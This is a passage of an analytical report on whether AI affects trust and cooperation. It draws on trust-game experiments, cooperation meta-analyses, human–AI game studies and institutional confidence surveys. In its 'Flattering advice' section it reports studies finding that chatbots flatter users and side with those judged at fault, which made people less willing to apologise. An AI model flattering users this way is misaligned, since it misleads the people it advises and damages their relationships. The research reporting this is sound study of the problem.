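Sending money is risky, so cautious people may send little even if they think well of others. Sapienza and colleagues measured students' attitudes to risk by having them choose between a sure sum and an even chance of $200 or nothing. Students sent about 90 cents more for every extra $5 they valued the gamble at. Ermisch and colleagues found no such link with general willingness to take risks. Experimenters can add a similar lottery and adjust for the answers, or they can measure trust by asking senders how much they expect back.

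Generosity is harder to remove from the measure. In the Chicago game, a sender who gave up $12.50 or less still ended up with at least as much as the receiver, even if nothing came back. At these low amounts, what senders expected to get back didn't predict how much they sent, and Sapienza and colleagues regard such transfers as closer to charity than to trust. The British game avoids small gifts by making senders give all or nothing. Starting both players with equal sums, as in the original game, removes the wish to even out their holdings.

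People may also fear betrayal more than they fear losing the same money by bad luck. On a scale from 0 to 10, British participants rated their general willingness to take risks at 4.4 but their willingness to take risks in trusting strangers at 3.4. Sapienza and colleagues think this fear distorts the measure of trust, because they take trust to be a belief about what others will do. But if trust includes a willingness to risk betrayal, a growing fear of betrayal is itself a loss of trust. News stories about cloned voices might increase that fear without changing anyone's estimate of how many people are honest.

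Critics also say that people might behave differently if more money were at stake. Naef and Schupp compared Germans who started with 10 euros with others who started with 100, and both groups sent about half. They also describe a study in rural Bangladesh in which senders sent 55% when the stakes were equivalent to 67 dollars, 46% at 337 dollars and 38% at 1,683 dollars. The game seems dependable for small and moderate sums, but it is less useful for predicting whether someone would hand over their savings.

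Most experiments use students, who are easy to recruit but may not behave like other people. In the German data, students sent 61% of their money and everyone else sent 50%, though there were only 47 students. But in a Dutch study, students sent much less than the general population. No fixed correction would work for both countries, so the best remedy is to play the game with a representative sample, as the German and British researchers tried to do.

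People can refuse to play trust games. In the long-running German household panel, whose members already knew the survey organization, those who refused were no less trusting than those who took part. Among people the organization was contacting for the first time, those who refused reported having behaved less trustingly in the past. If AI-enabled fraud makes people warier of unknown callers, the least trusting may drop out of new experiments, and the average amount sent could hold steady while trust in the population fell.

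Players must also believe that their partner is a real person. Ermisch and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a large proportion of participants doubted this. Such doubts could spread as automated accounts become more common, and a sender who keeps the money because they suspect their partner is a program isn't showing distrust of people.

One clear advantage of the trust game over surveys is that it is less affected by people's desire to make a good impression. Naef and Schupp found that people with this desire report slightly more trust in surveys, but they found no significant link between the desire and the amount sent in their game, where the interviewer never sees the decision.

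### Sixty years of experiments

Researchers can test whether cooperation has changed by combining experiments from different years in a cross-temporal meta-analysis. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) pooled 511 American studies of social dilemmas conducted between 1956 and 2017. The studies had more than 63,000 participants, according to *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years*, a statement from VU Amsterdam, the university of several of the researchers. Cooperation rose slightly, while stated trust fell over much of the same period.

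Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024) did the same for 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019 in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*. The studies had 29,249 participants in total, and the average age in each study was between 18 and 28. Cooperation rose there too, and faster than in the United States. Earlier Chinese research had reported that trust between people was falling, so trust and cooperation may have moved in opposite directions in both countries.

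These trends are small compared with the differences between experiments. In the Chinese analysis, the year of the study accounted for only about 1% of the variation in cooperation rates. Letting players communicate raised cooperation by about as much as 35 years of the upward trend, and letting them reward or punish one another raised it by about as much as 18 years. A gradual change in the kinds of games researchers ran could therefore create or hide a trend. Yuan, Wu and colleagues found a slightly steeper rise after adjusting for several features of the games, which makes it less likely that changes in the games explain the rise, but they could only adjust for features they had recorded.

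The causes are uncertain. VU Amsterdam quotes Paul van Lange, one of the researchers, who thinks it plausible that people in urban, anonymous societies gradually learn to cooperate with strangers because they often depend on them. In China, cooperation rose along with income, urbanization, higher education and internet use. Because these all rose together, the correlations can't show which of them mattered, if any did.

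### Why the measures might diverge

Cooperation rose while trust fell, which is puzzling because many people cooperate only if they expect others to. Americans may have become more pessimistic about people in general but not about the fellow students they met in experiments. The two records also describe different groups, since the survey samples adults of all ages and most participants in the American experiments were college students.

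Another possibility is that laboratories shelter people from the dangers they face elsewhere. The experimenter enforces the rules, the most anyone can lose is usually a small sum the experimenter gave them, and nobody can play under several false names. In the earlier worked example, the same few fraudsters made more approaches. A trust game that recruited people from that population would find the same share of honest players as before, because it samples people rather than the approaches that someone answering the phone receives.

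The divergence may also reflect mistaken beliefs about other people. *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China* (Liu, Spadaro and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 628 Americans and 449 Chinese, according to its abstract as reprinted on the website Human Progress. Participants estimated how likely others would be to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma at various times between 1960 and 2030. In both countries, people believed that cooperation was declining, contrary to the experimental record.

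People also seem to underestimate how cooperative others are today. Armin Falk and colleagues ran a cooperation experiment with more than 101,000 people in 125 countries through the 2021 and 2022 Gallup World Poll. According to the Frankfurt research institute SAFE (2026), each participant chose between a higher payoff and a lower one that would trigger a donation to fight global warming if another participant also chose it. The University of Bonn (2026) reports that 69% cooperated and that people systematically underestimated others' willingness to do so. Some participants may have cared more about the climate than about cooperating, so the 69% is specific to this design.

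The standard question alone would have suggested that American social cohesion was breaking down, while the games alone would have suggested that it was slowly improving. Relying on either measure alone could be similarly misleading about AI. If stated trust fell over the next five years while cooperation in identical games stayed the same, that would suggest that people had become more pessimistic or more careful, but were not treating one another worse in safe settings. If cooperation in the games also fell, the damage would probably be more serious.

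The trust game records both how much senders send and what share receivers return, so it can help show whether a fall in trust is justified. If senders sent less but receivers kept returning the same share, senders would have become warier than their partners deserved. If receivers also returned less, the wariness would be at least partly justified.

None of this evidence yet shows how AI has affected trust or cooperation. The American meta-analysis ends in 2017 and the Chinese one in 2019, before generative AI became widely used. The experiment by Falk and colleagues is a better baseline, because it used representative samples just before that change and researchers could repeat it with the same rules. Ermisch and colleagues note that adding a game to an existing survey costs little compared with reaching the participants. They suggest a rougher, cheaper substitute, which is to ask people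 regularly how willing they are to take risks in trusting strangers. This would track willingness to trust, but not whether strangers are trustworthy.

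## What experiments with AI partners and AI users have found

Since generative AI came into wide use, researchers have put it into the same kinds of games. Their experiments address three different questions:

- How do people treat an AI?
- How do they treat a person who uses AI?
- Does contact with AI change how people later treat one another?

Only the last question is directly about trust in society, because people can cheat a chatbot, or resent a colleague who uses one, and still trust other people as much as before.

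### How people treat an AI

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play two-player games for money. ChatGPT sometimes made one player's decisions, but that player still received the winnings. Another 647 people had difficulty telling ChatGPT's decisions from human ones.

People trusted and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that 73% of senders in an all-or-nothing trust game trusted a partner who made their own decisions, compared with 62% when ChatGPT decided for the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, 57% cooperated with a human decision-maker and 49% with ChatGPT. Receivers in the trust game also returned less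 when ChatGPT had decided to trust them. Across five games, these reactions lowered expected earnings by 6%.

Some participants first answered seven questions about their personality so that ChatGPT could make the decisions they might have made. Their partners did not treat ChatGPT any better as a result.

The drop disappeared when players didn't know whether their partner or ChatGPT was deciding. They treated this unknown decision-maker about as well as a known human, even though they expected many partners to delegate. Partners delegated 42% of their decisions when they could do so secretly, and 38% when the other player would know. Much everyday AI use resembles secret delegation, since someone who receives a polite email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. People may therefore go on cooperating as before in such cases until a label or a mistake reveals the AI.

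Two experiments from 2026 found no penalty for machines. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, most of them against GPT-5.2, a much newer model from OpenAI. Each player earned 30 points in a round if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a match lasted five rounds on average.

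Without chatting, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. Pairs of humans who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people did with the AI, though by the last three matches the difference was no longer statistically significant.

People's most common strategy against a human was tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move, while their most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate whatever happened. But Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs who played without chatting, so their results can't show whether people penalize a machine they can't talk to.

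In the other experiment, reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people play a public goods game with a simple computer program. They told some groups that this fourth player was a human and others that it was an AI. Each player could contribute up to 100 tokens in each of ten rounds. Among the 236 participants in the final sample, average contributions differed by less than half a token between the two conditions, and the analysis ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens.

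The players saw only the group's total, which makes this a weak test of how people treat an AI. Contributions barely differed between groups whose fourth member gave everything and groups whose fourth member gave nothing. People who didn't react to how much the fourth member gave had little reason to react to its label. Mutzner and colleagues accept that the result may not hold when players can see what each member did. They contrast it with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people who believed that all their partners were machines did cooperate less.

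### Why the results differ

Communication probably explains much of the difference between the results of the two prisoner's dilemma studies. In the earlier study, people did not communicate with ChatGPT, and those who found its decisions hard to predict reacted more strongly against it. In the later one, GPT-5.2 could tell people what it intended to do, and it then opened by cooperating in at least nine out of ten matches.

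Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but in the repeated game a player who betrays a partner and never regains that partner's cooperation can expect about 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points, compared with 5 × 30 = 150 from steady cooperation. People may therefore have cooperated with GPT-5.2 out of self-interest, whereas cooperating with ChatGPT's user in a one-off game required some goodwill.

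It also matters who receives an AI's winnings. If no one does, exploiting the AI hurts nobody, and low cooperation may show only that people don't care about enriching a machine. Dvorak and colleagues ruled out this explanation by paying the AI's winnings to a real person. In the public goods game, a contribution still benefited two other people when the third other player was supposedly an AI, so most of the reason to be generous remained.

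The newer model may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect. Familiarity alone does not seem to explain the difference, because previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the drop.

People may also hold machines to different norms. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) paid 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to predict how others would judge ways of dividing money. Participants expected others to find a division less appropriate if an AI made it on someone's behalf than if the person made it directly. They also considered it more acceptable to reject an offer from a machine. Someone may therefore cooperate less with an AI because they believe a shared norm allows it, even if they don't fear being cheated.

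Results also vary by culture. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with more and less humanlike designs on 2,400 people in six countries. The humanlike designs did not raise trust in the chatbot everywhere, whether trust was measured by a survey or a trust game, so a result from one country is a poor guide to trust in AI elsewhere.

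### How people treat a person who uses AI

Using AI can make others think that someone hasn't earned their reward. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to punish others for using AI. They recruited workers to count emojis in five pictures for a bonus of up to £1. Most could press a button to see an AI's answer, which was always correct. Then 491 people from a sample chosen to represent the British population each received 40p and could spend some of it to reduce a worker's bonus by 5p for each penny spent. Nobody gained from the reduction.

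The more a worker had relied on AI, the more of the bonus people destroyed:

| Tasks solved with AI | Bonus destroyed when AI use was observed | Bonus destroyed when the worker reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed on average about 36% of the bonus of workers who used AI for every task, compared with about 10% for workers who had no access to AI. A minority of harsh punishers raised the average for full users, and half of the participants destroyed no more than 20% of a full user's bonus. Punishment was also cheap, since destroying 36% of the bonus cost only about 7p.

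The top row is the most relevant to trust. Workers who said they hadn't used AI lost slightly more than workers the experimenters had seen not using it, which suggests that some people doubted the claim. If such doubt spread, honest people would find it harder to get credit for their own work. But the gap was under two points, and workers who said they hadn't used AI did not lose significantly more than workers who never had access to it.

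The design may have made people more punitive than they would be at work. Each participant judged every level of AI use in turn, which drew attention to the differences, and could only destroy money or leave it alone. Counting emojis also had no purpose beyond earning the bonus, so a worker who used AI seemed to be collecting pay without doing the job. An employer who needs a report may not mind how it was written.

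Dvorak and colleagues found no comparable penalty for choosing to use AI. Participants treated a partner who chose to delegate to ChatGPT about the same as one whose decisions were randomly assigned to it, and they considered open delegation fairly appropriate. Delegating in this experiment gave no obvious unfair advantage, so the two findings are consistent if people object mainly to unearned rewards and less to AI itself.

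Punishment might also weaken as AI becomes ordinary. Participants who often used AI increased their punishment less steeply as a worker's reliance on it rose. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who disapprove of AI avoid using it. The five studies in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* add some support for the idea that norms matter. They found that people treat others differently depending on whether those others deal with bots or humans, and that making the shared norm clear may increase the trust people gain by following it.

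### Whether contact with AI changes how people treat one another

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments with 4,171 American adults, reported in Harrell and Traeger's *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025). Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed to be either a bot or a human, but a simple program made the partner's moves in both cases. They then played ten rounds with another participant.

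People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the new person. Their odds of cooperating were 52% lower in one experiment and 26% lower in the other. Someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would do so about 42% or 53% of the time, respectively. The change in a group's average would be somewhat smaller, because these estimates compare individuals who are otherwise alike.

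The larger effect came from the experiment that always paired people who had just had the same kind of partner, so people who had played with a bot met each other. They were also more likely to suspect that their new human partner was another bot. When Harrell and Traeger then paired people at random, the difference in suspicion disappeared and a smaller effect on cooperation remained. Random pairing is the cleaner test, but the original pairing may be more realistic if nearly everyone deals with AI, because two people who meet will usually both have done so.

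The earlier partner's behavior also mattered. People cooperated more with the newcomer after playing against tit-for-tat than after playing against random moves, whether the earlier partner was a supposed human or a bot. With random pairing, the odds of cooperating were 1.93 times as high after tit-for-tat, though this benefit had faded by the fifth round. Multiplying 1.93 by 0.74, the odds ratio for having played a bot, gives a combined odds ratio of about 1.4. On these estimates, someone who had played a bot that reciprocated would at first be more cooperative than someone who had played a human who chose at random.

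Harrell and Traeger also found that people felt less empathy for a partner they believed to be a bot, and that this partly explained why they cooperated less with the next human.

A brief conversation with a chatbot can have a similar effect on how people judge others. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) had participants spend two and a half minutes inventing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants thought it was a person called Alex. They then rated a caption supposedly written by someone else. Those who knew their partner was an AI gave ratings that were lower by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. This means that a random person from this group would give a lower rating than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time. However, rating a stranger's caption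 lower is very different from distrusting the stranger.

Other results are less clear. After their public goods game, Mutzner and colleagues had participants play a single prisoner's dilemma with someone from the group. The presence of a supposed AI in the group made no detectable difference to whether cooperation carried over from the first game. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomized experiments in which exposure to AI changed how human teammates talked to one another, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were. These changes do not necessarily make team members less willing to trust strangers.

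### Flattering advice

AI can also affect relationships through the advice it gives. Chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

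Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received approval were 28% and 21% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship in the imagined conflicts, and 10% less willing in the real ones. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

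In one of the experiments, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Approving replies had the same effect in both groups, so the flattery caused it, and a flattering friend could do the same damage. AI is a particular concern because it flatters more than people do and is available at any hour.

There was also no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The 10% is therefore the difference in willingness to make up between people who got flattering replies and people who got critical ones. It doesn't show whether people who consult a chatbot are less willing than people who consult nobody. A chatbot that challenged its users might even make them more willing.

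### Driving assistance and taking turns

Some of the clearest evidence that automation can displace cooperation comes from a driving experiment rather than a chatbot study. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people steer small robot cars over the internet. The two cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and whoever arrived sooner earned more. They would crash unless someone left the road and slowed down. Over ten rounds, the fair solution was to take turns giving way.

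When people drove manually and could send each other short messages such as "Thank you!", they took turns giving way in 24.7% of rounds. Automatic braking left turn-taking intact, and it made people give way more often in pairs that couldn't send messages. Automatic steering, which swerved both cars at the last moment, eliminated turn-taking.

Much of this follows from the changed incentives. Once the cars could no longer crash head-on, driving straight at the other person was always at least as profitable as giving way, so drivers may have stopped being considerate without thinking any worse of each other. The effect persisted after the researchers switched the steering off, which is better evidence that norms changed. However, that part of the study had only 15 pairs, who drove five more rounds with the same partner, so it can't show whether they would have treated anyone else differently.

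In a later experiment, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues found that a more realistic setting encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate (*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, 2025). When they added automatic steering, the shift towards self-interest outweighed this benefit.

### From the laboratory to society

We would need at least five premises to conclude from these experiments that AI is lowering trust in society. Some have more support than others, and the evidence is weakest on whether the effects last.

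1. Contact with AI makes people treat others worse. Harrell and Traeger's random pairing and the caption experiments support this, though Mutzner and colleagues found no such effect. The flattery and driving studies show something narrower, which is that particular kinds of advice and assistance do harm.

2. Everyday AI has the same effect as the AI in the experiments. Harrell and Traeger used simple programs that competed with people for money, whereas most people use a chatbot as a helper. Chatbots can also be very cooperative, as GPT-5.2 was, and cooperative partners made people kinder to the next person. The net effect of everyday use could therefore go either way.

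3. The effect lasts. Researchers measured it within minutes, and Tey and colleagues say that its duration is unknown. Suppose contact with AI lowers a person's chance of cooperating from 60% to 53%, but only a tenth of people's dealings with others take place before the effect wears off. Average cooperation would fall by 0.7 percentage points. If the effect never wore off, the fall would be 7 points. An experiment that assigned people to use or avoid chatbots for several months, and then had them play with strangers, would test this directly.

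4. AI replaces human contact. In the bot and caption experiments, the comparison group had just dealt with a supposed human, which may itself have made them friendlier. The results therefore fit someone who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague. They say less about someone who uses a chatbot for a task they would otherwise have done alone. The essay *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* questions the wider assumption that habits formed with AI assistants carry over to people, and calls the effect on real-life interactions unclear.

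5. The effect reaches people in general. Harrell and Traeger come closest to showing this, because their participants went on to play with someone new. Cheng and colleagues studied conflicts between people who mostly knew each other, which is closer to particularized trust. And since stated trust only weakly predicts behaviour in games, even a lasting fall in cooperation with strangers might hardly change the number who say that most people can be trusted.

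## Confidence in institutions and trust in AI

AI could change how much people trust governments, courts and the police without changing how much they trust one another. Trust games probably wouldn't detect such a change, so researchers rely on surveys, and several organizations combine the answers into indices of confidence in institutions.

### How the main indices work

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has run its Trust Survey every two years since 2021. Respondents rate their trust in each institution from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD counts 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), 40% of people in the 33 member countries that took part in 2025 had high or moderately high trust in their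 national government, and 43% had low or no trust.

The 40% figure is an average of national results that gives each country equal weight, so Iceland counts as much as Germany. The United States did not take part. In most countries, the polling company Ipsos ran the survey online and used quotas to match the population instead of sampling at random. Anyone who answers 6 or higher counts as trusting, so the published share can hold steady while trust weakens, for example if people drop from 10 to 6.

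Gallup has asked Americans about their confidence in institutions since 1973. It asks "how much confidence you, yourself, have in each one" and offers four answers: a great deal, quite a lot, some, or very little (Gallup, 2026). Gallup adds the percentages of people who chose the top two answers for each institution, then averages the totals across institutions. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the average was 27% in June 2026, one percentage point above the record low of 2023. It covers 14 institutions, including Congress, the police, banks, newspapers and organized religion. The sample was 1,001 adults, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026).

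The longest American series began in 1958, when the National Election Study asked how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Other pollsters have repeated the question, and Pew Research Center compiles the results. Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, reports that 17% of Americans answered "just about always" or "most of the time" in September 2025, compared with 73% in 1958. Polls that ask the same question can still differ widely. In October 2008, one poll found 17% and another found 31%. Pew therefore also publishes a three-survey moving average.

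Gallup asks separately about trust in the federal government to handle domestic problems and international ones. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that both figures were at record lows in October 2026, as was trust in each of the three branches of government.

The Edelman Trust Barometer, which gets wide press coverage every January, is a survey of how far people in more than two dozen countries trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organizations to do what is right. Edelman, the public relations firm that produces it, averages the results into an index. The firm sells companies advice on winning trust, so it gains if clients see trust as scarce and as something business can supply. This incentive is a good reason to look at the individual questions and their trends before accepting the theme of the year's report, though it doesn't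 make the numbers wrong. Readers can also compare the results with those from the OECD or a national survey where these cover the same country and institution.

### Party, economy and emergencies

Americans' reported trust in the federal government depends heavily on whether their own party holds the White House. In May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the federal government, according to Bell. By September 2025, with Donald Trump in office, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did. The national figure fell only from 22% to 17% over the same period.

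Gallup's average stayed at 28% from 2024 to 2025 despite a similar swing. Democrats' confidence fell by five points and Republicans' rose by nine, according to Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low*. Gallup concluded that confidence may depend less on how well institutions do their jobs than on who has power over them. By June 2026, Republicans were 13 points more confident than Democrats, the widest gap Gallup has recorded.

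We can partly allow for this by comparing years when the same party held the presidency. In March 2019, during Trump's first term, 17% of Americans trusted the federal government, the same share as in September 2025. Generative AI came into mass use between those dates. Democrats' trust was five points lower in 2025 than in 2019, and Republicans' was five points higher. If AI had caused a general loss of trust, both should have fallen. AI might still have reduced trust if something else raised Republicans' trust by more, but we see no sign of a large effect in the series.

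The economy can change survey answers even more. Greece lost a quarter of its output in the depression that began in 2009–10, and the share of Greeks who tended to trust their national government fell from above 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012. Trust has recovered slowly and unevenly. Greek unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, yet the OECD found that trust in the national government dropped between 2023 and 2025.

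If AI put large numbers of people out of work, confidence in government might fall as it does in a recession. The indices would then show a real effect of AI, but it would look the same as the effect of any other recession.

Emergencies can abruptly raise confidence in institutions. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, trust in the federal government rose from 31% in January 2001 to 55% in late October, after the September 11 attacks. The government's reliability is unlikely to have improved that much in nine months.

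### Institutions that move apart

An index that averages trust in several institutions can also hide differences between them. In *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (2025), Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues combined surveys conducted around the world between 1958 and 2019. They found that trust in representative institutions, such as parliaments and governments, had generally declined in recent decades, while trust in institutions that carry out policy and enforce the law, such as the civil service and the police, had held steady or risen.

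The level of trust also differs between institutions. In the 2025 OECD survey, 66% of people had high or moderately high trust in the armed forces, 63% in the police, 54% in the courts, 46% in local government and 45% in the national civil service. The gaps within a single country can be much larger than the gaps between these averages. In France, trust in local government was 30 percentage points higher than trust in the national government.

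The OECD observes that trust in different institutions within a country tends to rise and fall together from one survey to the next, with trust in the national government changing most. This is compatible with Valgarðsson and colleagues' finding that trust in parliaments has fallen over decades while trust in the police has risen. A popular new government may raise confidence in all institutions for a year or two even as those longer trends continue. Trust in different institutions can also diverge within two years, as in Norway, where trust in the national government rose substantially between 2023 and 2025 while trust in local government declined slightly.

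The American figures are also a poor guide to the rest of the world. In its World Poll, Gallup has asked about confidence in national institutions in about 140 countries and territories since 2006. Median confidence in the military, courts, elections and banks is higher than it was 20 years ago, according to FOX 29's *New poll shows where global confidence in key institutions stands*.

Institutions use AI for different purposes, so its effects on confidence in them may well differ. Suppose American police forces adopted a face-recognition system that led to a series of wrongful arrests, and confidence in the police fell by 14 points. If nothing else changed, Gallup's average for 14 institutions would fall by one point, too little to distinguish from sampling error. We would have to look at each institution separately to detect such an effect.

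### When low confidence is correct

O'Neill's argument that trust should match trustworthiness applies especially to institutions, because they can do great harm to people who trust them. An AI system used by the Dutch government led to wrongful fraud accusations against 26,000 families, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). The algorithm disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background. Dutch people who trusted their government less after learning of this had good evidence for doing so.

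A trust index would count the answers of people with good reason to distrust an institution the same way as those of people deceived by a fabricated video of a minister taking a bribe. Researchers could distinguish the two groups only by measuring the institution's performance, such as its error rate or waiting times.

The OECD survey includes a partial measure of this kind. In countries that took part in all three waves, satisfaction with administrative services, such as applying for an identity card, rose from 64% in 2021 to 65% in 2023 and 67% in 2025. Trust in the national government fell from 43% to 41% and then returned to 43%. People evidently judge their national government on much more than administrative services. The OECD found that satisfaction with services matters more for trust in the civil service and local government, so if AI made public offices faster and more accurate,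 trust in those bodies would be more likely to rise than trust in the national government.

### What people expect of government AI

In 2025 the OECD added a question about AI. It asked how confident people were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies' future use of AI would achieve six outcomes. These are the shares who answered 6 or more:

| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
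| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The OECD found that 35% of people were confident of none of the six outcomes, while 22% were confident of five or all six. It calls the first group "very skeptical", which is a little strong, because the group would include someone who gave the neutral answer of 5 to every item. For any given outcome, about a quarter of people answered neutrally or said "don't know".

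If people's confidence in each outcome had been unrelated to their confidence in the others, only about 6% would have lacked confidence in all six, far below the actual 35%. Many people therefore seem to have answered from a general attitude towards AI, government or both, though a habit of giving similar answers to a series of similar questions may also have contributed.

People who trusted their government were more hopeful about its use of AI, but people in countries with more trust in government were not consistently more hopeful. In Norway and Iceland, where most people trust the national government, more than 40% had low confidence in its use of AI. So did more than 40% in Latvia and Slovakia, where trust is lower.

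Both patterns can hold at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60% of people trust the government in one country and 30% do in another. In the first country, 40% of those who trust the government and 20% of those who don't are hopeful about its AI. In the second, the figures are 60% and 20%. People who trust the government are more hopeful in both countries, yet 32% of the population is hopeful in each.

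None of this shows that AI has changed trust in government. Trust in government may instead lead people to expect it to use AI well. The OECD's statistical analysis follows this direction, using trust and opinions of government to predict how many of the six outcomes people are confident of. The best predictor was a belief that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. People who held this belief were confident of 0.75 more outcomes than otherwise similar people who didn't.

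Other research also treats trust as the cause. In *Humans vs. AI*, Araujo, Brosius and colleagues surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries and found that trust and political attitudes generally shaped how people saw automated decisions. A review of public attitudes, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), describes a "trust transfer" between local government, political leaders and the AI systems that governments use.

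Political allegiance could also produce the association, because supporters of the governing party probably trust the government more and expect better results from whatever it does, including its use of AI. The OECD's analysis of the AI question adjusted for demographic characteristics, education, country and knowledge of AI, but not for how people voted.

The OECD argues that AI could raise trust by improving services, because satisfied users trust the civil service more. Each step is plausible, but the survey has not shown that anyone's trust rose because an office adopted AI. The AI question was new in 2025, so no earlier wave can show whether hopes for AI rose before or after trust did.

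The ordinary trust question was asked in earlier waves of the survey. Chatbots spread rapidly between 2023 and 2025, and trust in the national government did not fall on average across the 29 countries surveyed in both years. The share of people with high or moderately high trust went from 40.0% to 40.7%.

### Experiments on AI and institutions

Experiments can avoid the problem of direction by randomly choosing who is prompted to think about AI. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, asked Americans how much they trusted the people in charge of various institutions to do what is best for society. Some respondents were asked about the institution alone, and others about the same kind of institution "that use[s] Artificial Intelligence systems". They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and each average below is based on more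 than 700 responses.

| Institution | AI not mentioned | Described as using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 |

Mentioning AI lowered trust in three of the institutions and slightly raised it in government agencies. Collins and Jones found the rise puzzling and suggested that Americans may trust their government even less than they trust AI. The table is consistent with this, since the averages are closer together when the question mentions AI. That would happen if people combined their opinion of each institution with a single opinion of AI, in which case the experiment partly measured trust in AI.

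The penalty wasn't always specific to AI. Companies that trained workers to notice their unconscious prejudices scored 3.29, slightly lower than companies that used AI. The wording may also have led people to think of technology giants instead of businesses in general. The data come from July 2020 to April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), a more recent British experiment, measured trust in government as a whole. Its 1,198 participants read three short descriptions of how the state handles tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some versions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it faster and more consistently. A third set described the same benefits but added a problem: the state could no longer manage without the AI, people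 could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them.

Reading only about AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. Adding any of the problems lowered trust below the level for human officials. People also felt less in control whenever AI was involved, even when they read only about its benefits. On a scale from 1 to 7, their sense of losing control averaged 4.14 with human officials and about 5.4 when the description included a problem.

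Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains win people over but the loss of control later turns them against the government. The experiment is consistent with this, but it did not follow participants over time. They imagined each system and answered immediately.

The descriptions were also very one-sided. In the versions with human officials, work was slow and prone to error, and the one about bail mentioned reduced trust in the courts. A faster service staffed entirely by people might have raised trust just as much. The versions with problems were equally one-sided, with experts fired and officials who automatically approved the machine's proposals. The results show that AI can raise or lower trust in government, depending on what people believe it does.

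AI may also change how people see officials who don't use it. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. They asked about selection by AI and selection by human recruiters, in random order. People asked about AI first were more worried about discrimination by humans than people asked about humans first, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*.

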